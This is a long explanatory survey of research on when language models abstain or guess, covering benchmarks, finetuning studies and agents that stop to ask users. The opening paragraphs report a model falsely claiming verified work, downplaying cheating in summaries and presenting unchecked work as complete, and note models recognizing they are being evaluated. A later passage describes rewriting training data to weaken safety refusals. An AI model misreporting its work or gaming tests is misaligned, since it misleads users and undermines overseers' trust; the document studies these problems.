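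Sol still made false claims in harder work. In one case inside the company, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. The script had assigned the expected value instead of calculating it. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. In its reasoning, Sol described some of its strategies as cheating, but it often played them down or left them out of its summaries for the user.

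OpenAI's review of another set of failures helps explain how a false claim can follow from honest reasoning. The review covered impossible coding tasks and tasks with unreliable tools, in which a monitor reading only Sol's reasoning had missed a misleading response. Sol recognized that its tools were unavailable, but often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to tell the user. Its final response could then present unchecked work as complete. A model can therefore recognize an obstacle and still fail to report it, just as some reasoning models recognize that a problem has no solution and then answer it anyway.

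GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better than Sol on two such tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often as Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. When a question required a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so the difference came from the models themselves. The results don't show which part of Astra's training was responsible, because OpenAI changed several parts, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

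Astra also recognizes tests more often. Apollo Research found that at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of that rate, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. On a set of very difficult hacking problems, much of Astra's reasoning about grading concerned whether someone had made the task impossible on purpose. A model that reasons this way may admit failure more readily than it would in ordinary work, where obstacles are accidental.

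Recreated coding sessions from inside OpenAI are closer to ordinary work, although Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating success, in 19.5% of Sol's sessions and 13.6% of Astra's. This fall of about 30% is much smaller than the differences on the two dedicated tests, but the flags cover many problems besides false claims of completion.

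## Released models compared: how often each guesses when it does not know

OpenAI's system cards mostly compare the company's models with each other. Measuring how much fallbacks differ between developers requires giving many companies' models the same questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) did this in *AA-Omniscience*, which tested 36 models on hard factual questions. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and has since tested many newer ones. The results resemble a natural experiment, because each developer chose its own training and all the models took the same test. But the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much more.

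### How the test treats a guess

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A program built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short answer. The models have no web search or other tools. They are told to give just the answer, and that admitting they don't know is better than getting it wrong. The test therefore measures what a model does when invited to abstain, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary conversation.

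A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coke, a fuel made from coal. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is less exact, and 28.0 is incorrect. If c, i, p and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect, partially correct and unattempted answers, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + i + p + a),

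hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so under the threshold rule a model should answer when it has an above 50% chance of being right. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new edition has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

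### What the hallucination rate hides

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model got right. A model's share of wrong answers across all questions equals its hallucination rate times the share of questions it didn't get right, or its accuracy minus its net score. The table gives this share for eight models on the original edition. Jackson and colleagues measured the first four, and Artificial Analysis added the others later.

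| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | about 90% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 63% | 51% | about 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 70% | 24% |

The row for Astra is rougher than the rest because it combines the hallucination rate at maximum reasoning effort with the net score at a lower setting. This assumes the hallucination rate is similar at both settings.

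Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is almost three times Haiku's, but the two models give wrong answers to about the same share of questions, because Fable gets four times as many right and has fewer left to get wrong. The last column shows how often an answer will mislead someone. The hallucination rate comes closer to measuring what a model does when it does not know the answer, but it also has faults.

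The hallucination rate can count sensible answers against a model. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Under this test's scoring, it should answer them all, because doing so earns 60 − 40 = 20 points on average. But its hallucination rate on those questions is 100%, because the calculation excludes the 60 right answers and the remaining 40 are all wrong.

A model's guessing rate can also rise when it learns more. The new edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Fable therefore answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, out of the 32% it does not answer correctly, and its rate is 22 / 32, or 69%. If it learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones it now abstains on, it would make no new mistakes, but its rate would rise to 22 / 31, or 71%.

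A very low rate can mean that a model hardly answers anything. On a 2026 leaderboard for the original edition, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It abstained or gave a partially correct answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Models of that size know few of the answers, so it probably abstained on almost every question. An assistant like this rarely misleads anyone, but it is of little use for looking up facts.

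The lowest rates on the new edition are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Carbon also has the highest net score, 54. If A is its accuracy, then

A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54,

which gives an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% of all questions answered wrongly. Compared with Fable 5.1, Carbon gives up about 9 right answers in every 100 questions and avoids about 17 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining scores 0, Carbon does better whenever a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

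Argon's 4% is less impressive than it looks, because Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. This follows from its few mistakes and its net score, which is outside the top three and so is at most 46. Compared with Carbon, Argon gives two or three fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but at least ten fewer right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right one does good, which might be true of questions about drug doses but not of most questions.

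### Knowledge and fallback can change separately

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions because it guessed more often when it didn't know. Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger and newer Chinese model, because Llama guessed less.

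Successive models from one developer give a closer comparison, since they are likely to share more of their training. Google's Gemini models changed first in accuracy and then in how often they guessed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than any earlier model on the test but had the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro then got 55% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 56% and 40% for its predecessor. If the newer model lost right answers by abstaining more, it gained almost as many on other questions.

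Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next generation, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. On the same rough assumption as in the table, wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%. GPT-5, released almost a year before Sol, had a lower hallucination rate of 81%, so the rate had not been falling steadily as OpenAI's models became more capable.

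These changes are far too large to be noise. Jackson and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with a sample of models, and the net scores barely varied.

### What a low rate says about training

Several kinds of training could produce the same answers on a leaderboard. A developer might have rewarded abstention directly, or finetuned the model on questions relabelled "I don't know". The model might have become better at judging its own answers. It might also just follow instructions more closely, since the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. In Moon's experiments, rewording such an instruction changed small models' abstention rates by tens of percentage points, so some of the difference between released models may come from how each responds to this prompt. A model's guessing rate is therefore not enough to tell whether its developer tried to reduce guessing.

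Developers have a reason to care about the result because it affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. The ranking combines nine tests, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience counting for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a prominent ranking in which a wrong guess can lower a model's score. But we can't conclude from the dates that the weighting caused any developer to change its training.

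Meta says it trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had confidently got wrong. When Artificial Analysis launched its test, Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 51%, and the 8-billion-parameter version did well on invented names. These results suggest that the training helped, but Meta published no version without this training for comparison.

Some leaderboard entries describe more than one model. Those for Fable 5.1 are labeled "Default Fallback" because Anthropic's safety policies send some requests to a different Claude model, regardless of whether Fable 5.1 knows the answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that for the earlier Fable 5 this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, mostly on science questions, and that the published scores combine the two models' answers.

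### Web search and hedged answers

Many assistants can search the web, so a test without search may be a poor measure of how often they mislead people in practice. Artificial Analysis replies that a model needs knowledge to search well. Asked about "MCP", a model that doesn't know the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial assistants recognize invented terms, probably because it returns no matches. They expect it to help less with rare terms that return a few pages, and with languages other than English. Hospitals and security agencies may also forbid models to search. Still, the leaderboard is less informative for ordinary users, who will often have search switched on.

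The test also has no category for a doubtful answer. In one grading example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model responds that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the response is graded as not attempted. A user might have found the two names helpful, but would have been poorly served if both had been wrong. Models are also prompted to give the answer without explanation, which discourages hedging. The results therefore show how models choose between answering and abstaining when they have little room to hedge.

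### Unanswerable questions, model size and reasoning

Every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer. AbstentionBench tests the opposite case, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, alongside ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets to build it. The final benchmark has 20, and they cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer,
- the question rests on a false premise,
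- the answer may have changed since the model's training,
- the answer depends on personal opinion,
- the background given lacks a necessary detail, or
- it is unclear what the user wants.

The researchers made three of the datasets from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question of each problem. A word problem about a bakery might become "How many loaves are left?"

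The main measure is recall. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing, even without the words "I don't know". A small Llama model graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Their recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. No model had the highest recall on every dataset, and Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, did about as well on average as GPT-4o. Average recall was almost the same for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

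Models that were more accurate on the answerable questions did not reliably abstain better either. They abstained more often when they should on the shortened word problems, but less often on questions about facts that had changed since training. Perhaps detecting a missing number takes some mathematical skill, while a model that has learned an outdated answer well is more likely to give it.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair have the same size and pretraining, so those can't explain a difference in abstention. With reasoning training, abstention fell by 24% on average, and it also fell on mathematics and science, where the training had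 made s1.1 more accurate. In one example, s1.1 made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it.

The researchers then cut off s1.1's reasoning after different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers did, so the model had often raised a problem in its reasoning and then answered as if there were none. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favoured definite answers, which fits the later experiments on the hallucination tax. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

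The researchers recovered some of the loss with a prompt describing when a model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstention. The researchers doubt that the prompt improves a model's judgement of what it can answer.

Newer reasoning models can abstain, though how well depends on the test. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% hallucination rate at a high reasoning setting, so reasoning doesn't prevent a model from being cautious when it doesn't know the answer. But GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it can't do a task, still failed to abstain on nearly half of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues measured probably reflects how developers trained reasoning models at the time, and may not be a lasting effect of reasoning.

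### From invented names to rare ones

PhantomBench, the test of invented terms and names, makes it easier to separate a model's fallback from its knowledge, because training could not have taught the model the right answer. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Some of the rest might still exist, but a model is unlikely to know them.

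The wording of the question made a large difference. On the full set, six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller set of invented terms, where it failed 3% of the time on the first question and 35% on the second. Evidently, a model can be able to reject a term and still explain it when the question assumes the term is real. People rarely ask whether a word exists before asking what it means, so the higher rates are probably closer to everyday use.

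A later model can guess more often than its predecessor when it doesn't know the answer. Averaged over two subsets and four kinds of question, Google's open model Gemma 2 9B failed to abstain about 15% of the time, and the later, larger Gemma 3 12B about 71%. Google's commercial Gemini models showed the opposite trend on AA-Omniscience, with later releases guessing less often.

The results on reasoning agree only partly with AbstentionBench. Reasoning models were good at pointing out that a concept didn't exist, but on the other questions they usually hallucinated more than ordinary models. However, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, from low to medium cut its average hallucination rate from about 49% to 36%. Jung and Gonen suggest that the extra steps may help a model retrieve what it learned in training. The comparison leaves out responses that hit the length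 limit before reaching an answer, which happened more often at higher effort. If the model would have hallucinated in most of those cases, the true improvement is smaller.

Invented names are useful mainly as stand-ins for rare real ones, such as an uncommon disease, for which a tester may have no reliable answer to check against. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on invented concepts and on real ones that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection. Across 64 combinations of model, concept type and question type, the two rates had a correlation of 0.755, out of a maximum of 1. The correlation between the rates for invented and common concepts was only 0.322. This suggests that the link between invented and rare concepts doesn't come just from some models abstaining more on everything, which should have produced a similar correlation for common concepts.

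This lets a developer use invented names to test which models and kinds of question are likely to cause trouble with rare subjects. The results don't predict the response to any single question, because each of the 64 points is an average. The two rates can also differ even when they are highly correlated. *HalluHard* found that models abstained more on made-up items than on obscure real ones, so a test with invented names could rank models correctly and still make all of them look safer than they are.

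An abstention can also mislead. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which a model had declined to describe an invented concept. Eleven of them went on to give related information that was wrong or made up. PhantomBench counts these responses as successes because its score depends only on whether the model abstained.

Specialized versions of a model did not always behave like the original when they did not know the answer. MedGemma 4B, which Google adapted to medicine from Gemma 3 4B, failed to abstain on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, failed on 76%, compared with 67% for the original. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general Mistral model. Training on more legal text had apparently made the model better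 at producing plausible legal definitions but no better at recognizing invented terms.

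## Further finetuning and changed prompts: how the fallback is lost

Leaderboards test a model as its developer released it. Many companies finetune the model on their own documents or run it with their own prompts, and either can change what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

### Finetuning on new facts

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models admitted ignorance when asked about things outside their training data. They then finetuned them on one of three collections of facts that were new to the models: 20 contracts between invented companies, profiles of 200 invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025. Every training question had a specific answer.

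The test had 187 questions about other invented things, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Human judges counted a response as abstaining only if it clearly admitted ignorance and showed that the model had understood the question. The table shows how often the models abstained after finetuning on each collection.

| Finetuning method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
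|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 13% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| *R-Tuning* | <1% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 7% |
| Experience replay | 81% | 49% | 65% | 64% | 73% | 78% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Ordinary finetuning eliminated abstention in all six cases. For example, when asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama model responded that it had no information. After finetuning on the invented contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones, preserved little more abstention.

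The blind-guess hypothesis predicts this result, because every target was a specific answer to a question the models couldn't answer. *R-Tuning*, which labels answers as sure or unsure, may have failed for a related reason. If the model knew none of the answers beforehand, *R-Tuning* would label nearly every example unsure, and the model wouldn't learn to tell the two cases apart. Experience replay, which mixes examples of abstaining into the new data, worked much better but unevenly.

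### The signal and the response

A finetuned model might stop abstaining because it no longer detects which questions are unfamiliar, or because it still detects them but answers anyway. Shen and colleagues favour something close to the first explanation. They plotted Llama's internal numbers at the end of each question. Before finetuning, questions about well-known facts were separate from questions about the invented contracts and authors. After ordinary finetuning on the contracts, questions about the invented authors, which the model had still never seen, overlapped with questions about well-known facts.

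They also derived a limit on how much abstention can change:

change in abstention ≤ K × average movement of the final internal numbers on unknown questions,

where K is a constant that depends on the model and on how smoothly the abstention score varies. Abstention therefore can't collapse unless these numbers move a long way. But they could move a long way without known and unknown questions becoming mixed up, for example if both groups shifted together towards answering.

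Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found evidence for the second explanation. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, which made it much less likely to admit ignorance. They then trained simple classifiers on its internal numbers to separate answerable questions from questions with a false premise, and these worked well at every layer. Classifiers trained on the model before finetuning still worked on the finetuned version, so finetuning had barely changed this signal. After only 60 training updates on examples of admitting ignorance, the finetuned model again did so much more often.

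Neither result is conclusive. Shen and colleagues saw the two groups overlap in a plot of only a few directions, and the groups may still be separate in others. A classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use, and false premises may be easier to detect than plausible questions about unknown facts. The 60 updates could also have taught a new habit of declining. Together, the studies give good evidence that finetuning can remove the response while some of the signal remains, but weaker evidence that it destroys the signal.

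A similar gap can appear without further finetuning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* interrupted reasoning models partway through unanswerable problems and asked for an immediate answer. The interrupted models correctly abstained in a notable portion of the cases where they had made up an answer when allowed to finish.

### Preventing or repairing the loss

SEAT is a finetuning method that tries to prevent the loss. It freezes a random selection of the model's weights (80% worked best) and trains only the rest. It also makes a copy of each finetuning example with the subject's name replaced by an invented one, and penalizes the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model. The total loss is

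loss on the new facts + γ × difference from the original model on the altered examples,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model learns the delivery address in one company's contract, for instance, the penalty discourages it from giving an address for a company it has never heard of.

Both parts contributed. After finetuning on the contracts, Llama abstained on 63% of the test questions with the penalty alone, 81% with freezing alone and 95% with both. The models still learned almost all the new facts and recalled 99% of a set of well-known facts, so they hadn't just started to abstain on everything. Words such as "mythical" give away some of the 187 test questions, but abstention was still between 91% and 96% when the researchers tested models finetuned on the contracts using questions about the authors, and models finetuned on the authors using questions about the contracts.

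Shi, Wang and colleagues instead repair a model after finetuning. They look for neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the new task, and that finetuning changed the most. They return these to their earlier values, then adjust them to fit the rest of the network. They report that this recovered about a third of the lost honesty on average.

Their results on Llama after HotpotQA show why the choice of measure matters. On questions about concepts that don't exist, the repair widened the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions from 14 to 36 percentage points. On questions with false premises, the gap narrowed from 23 to 18 points, yet the F1 score rose from 57 to 68. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its declined questions that are unanswerable. If half the questions are unanswerable,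 a model that declines everything gets an F1 score of 67. The repaired model therefore probably declined more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable, in the false-premise test.

### Tracing abstention to single examples

If finetuning data can remove abstention, a developer might want to know which examples are responsible. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned four open base models on the same 64,000 general examples. They then used influence functions to estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the models' abstention on 300 separate questions, most of which had no known answer or a false premise.

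For each model, the researchers selected the 1,600 examples that supposedly did most to strengthen abstention and the 1,600 that did most to weaken it. One of the weakening examples was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", with a confident comparison as the target response. The researchers then retrained the models from the start after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses.

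Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked. The table shows the share of unanswerable test questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | Strengthening examples rewritten | Weakening examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
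| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting 1,600 examples, 2.5% of the data, raised abstention by 14 to 21 percentage points in the better case for each model, compared with 0 to 5 points for random examples. Rewriting 3,200 had a larger effect, and rewriting 800 had a smaller one. Deletion may have failed because the model could still learn much the same thing from the other 62,400 examples, whereas it learns something new from a rewritten example.

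Rewriting made the models more likely to abstain but no better at choosing when to. When OLMo 2 7B was trained on rewritten weakening examples, the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%, and the share of questions on which it chose correctly between answering and abstaining stayed at 70%. The gains were mostly on the kinds of question used to select the examples. On questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples was no better overall than rewriting random ones.

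The method also works in reverse with a fairly small number of examples. Rewriting the same examples with responses such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" made the models abstain less. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, and in one case OLMo 2 7B's score on a standard safety test fell from 0.84 to 0.42.

### An extra option in the prompt

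A prompt can also make a model abstain when it has no good reason to. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems in which a set of statements made a conclusion either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

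Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" made little difference, changing how often the models chose the third option by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models evidently inferred the option's purpose from its place beside "True" and "False".

To check whether the models could have solved these problems, the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is 2 × 0.66 − 1, or 32%. So roughly a third of the abstentions were on problems the model could solve, and the rest may reflect real uncertainty. A 66% chance of being right justifies answering only if a wrong answer loses less than about twice what a right one gains.

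The results also varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69% of the problems in one of the two collections, but most of this caution was reasonable, because it got only 52.5% of those problems right when it had to answer them.

Ordinary multiple-choice questions give better evidence that the prompt matters. Adding an "Unknown" option to them lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. GPT-5.4-nano got 51% of the questions in one difficult collection right, yet chose "Unknown" on only 6% of them. If a model abstained according to its chance of being right, its abstention rate would not differ so much between two sets of questions that are about equally hard for it.

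Part of the explanation may be that "Unknown" can mean either "I can't solve this" or "these statements don't settle it" in a logic problem. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen it, the models cited the problem rather than their own limits at least 94.6% of the time. Some of these "Unknown" responses are therefore probably wrong answers about logic rather than admissions of ignorance. The models still distinguished undecidable problems from decidable ones to some extent, since they chose "Unknown" on 85% of the undecidable ones.

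Ling and colleagues trace much of the effect to instruction tuning. Among smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruction-tuned versions chose "Unknown" much more often than the base versions, but the difference nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that finetuning data rewards the same response whether a question has no answer or is just too hard, so a small model learns to pick options like "Unknown" whenever a problem is hard.

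### Documents and background text

Companies often add documents to the prompt so that a model can answer questions about recent or private information. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested how this affects abstention using the computer game Minecraft. They asked 27 models 300 questions about features added to the game after the date of the documents available to the models. They counted an answer as an abstention only if the model admitted that it lacked the information. For example, Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and so gives no protection. The item had just been added, so the researchers counted this as a failure.

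They tested 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Adding five passages from the documents increased correct abstention in 38 of them, perhaps because the passages made it easier to see what was missing. But letting the models ask for up to two more rounds of passages lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions. Each question began with a short description of what the player was doing, and removing it raised correct abstention in all ten models tested this way.

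More complex material may also weaken the fallback. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered passages so that they no longer supported a reliable answer, for example by adding a contradiction. Claude 4 Sonnet declined for the right reason in 73.0% of cases on a benchmark with single passages, but in only 36.1% on a benchmark with several documents per question. The two benchmarks also used different questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop.

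### New subjects and question formats

A model trained to abstain on one set of trivia questions can also abstain on another, although less accurately. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tested a larger difference between training and test questions. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that held at a certain time, each with a passage to read. When the passage didn't support an answer, the target was "No Answer". They then tested the models on three sets of questions that don't depend on dates. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions.

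| Model and training | HellaSwag, everyday situations | MMLU, school and professional subjects | SQuAD, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no TimeQA training | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 7B, supervised finetuning | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 1.5B, no TimeQA training | 15% | 8% | 83% |
| 1.5B, supervised finetuning | 18% | 12% | 69% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 2% | 3% | <1% |

For the larger model, abstention carried over best to SQuAD, perhaps because both SQuAD and TimeQA are based on reading a passage. The gain on HellaSwag came with many more needless abstentions. After finetuning, 80% of the larger model's abstentions on HellaSwag were on answerable questions.

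Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention, probably because of the reward. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 and a wrong choice earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable. By the same reasoning as in the hallucination-tax experiments, a model that couldn't tell which ones they were would score higher by answering whenever its chance of getting an answerable question right was above about 7%. When the researchers raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, this threshold rose to 50% and the model abstained on everything. An and Xu's reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for correctly labelling its own confidence, transferred much better between collections of factual questions.

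More positively, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that abstention learned through reinforcement learning carried over to questions about obscure subjects, although the model still rarely abstained on MMLU.

Signals of ignorance seem to carry over more easily than the decision to abstain. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a classifier learned to predict from a model's internal numbers whether the model would solve school mathematics problems, and it worked nearly as well on olympiad problems without retraining. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) tested the signal and the decision separately, using small components trained to work with an unchanged 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers moved one component from its training dataset to HellaSwag, its score still ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one 93% of the time. But another component, moved to HellaSwag from a different dataset,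 made the right choice only 68.2% of the time, less than the 70.2% the model achieved when its prompt offered "cannot answer" as an option. The researchers attribute the loss to the answers and the rule for when to abstain, since the score transferred well. A developer moving to a new subject may be able to keep the signal, but should use questions from that subject to choose a new cut-off.

Some signals may carry over between different reasons for declining. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* describes work by Son and colleagues (2026) in which classifiers trained to detect refusals of harmful requests also detected abstentions for lack of knowledge. Classifiers trained on those abstentions did less well at detecting refusals.

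The transfer experiments on TimeQA and mathematics used English questions, so they don't show whether a model trained to abstain in English would also do so in Hausa or Bengali. Abstention might carry over if the model represents a question similarly in both languages, but a developer should test this rather than infer it from transfer between subjects.

### What a developer can guarantee

A developer who releases a model's weights can guarantee very little about its fallback after others finetune it. The developer can publish how often the original model abstains and recommend a method such as SEAT, but can't make anyone use it. Finetuning can remove the fallback even when nobody intends it to, since the finetuning data in the SEAT experiments contained only questions and correct answers about contracts, authors or news. Anyone who wants to remove the fallback can also train the model on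 responses chosen to do so.

A company that offers finetuning as a service has more control, because it runs the training. It can freeze weights, mix in examples of abstaining, or penalize departures from the original model. It can test the model before and after finetuning, and withhold a version that has lost its fallback. SEAT suits this arrangement because it needs only the customer's data and the original model. But Shen and colleagues tested it on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using factual questions that each had a clear subject. They didn't test it on data in which customers had deliberately included confident answers to unanswerable questions, or on very different tasks such as programming.

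The customer usually writes the prompt and chooses the documents, so a finetuning service can honestly promise only measured rates of correct and needless abstention for a particular version of the model, on stated questions and with a stated prompt. If the customer later adds an answer option or changes how the system searches for documents, someone has to measure those rates again.

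## Agents: stopping to ask a person or handing over the task

A model that answers questions decides once whether to answer, but an agent has to decide before every step whether it knows enough and has permission to continue. It may get no signal that a particular step needs more care. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent deletes old log files for ten minutes, then reaches a folder that could be a forgotten copy or someone's only backup. It can delete the folder as easily as the log files, but it doesn't know whether the owner would want it to.

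The threshold rule for abstaining still applies, but the threshold is higher when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose a correct step earns 1 point, asking loses 0.1 points because the work stops until someone replies, and deleting the only backup loses 99. The agent should continue without asking only if its chance of being right is above (−0.1 + 99) / (1 + 99), or 98.9%. If it could restore what it deleted, so that a mistake lost only 1 point, the threshold would be (−0.1 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 45%.

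Small risks also add up over a long task. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 independent steps right has only a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. Asking the user at every step would prevent this, but the user might as well do the work themselves. OpenAI also counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault.

### How often a coding agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its questions increased faster. According to the software company Cosmic, the study found that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and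 people interrupted it in 7.1%, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts.

The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), getting missing passwords or access (12%), and getting approval before acting (11%).

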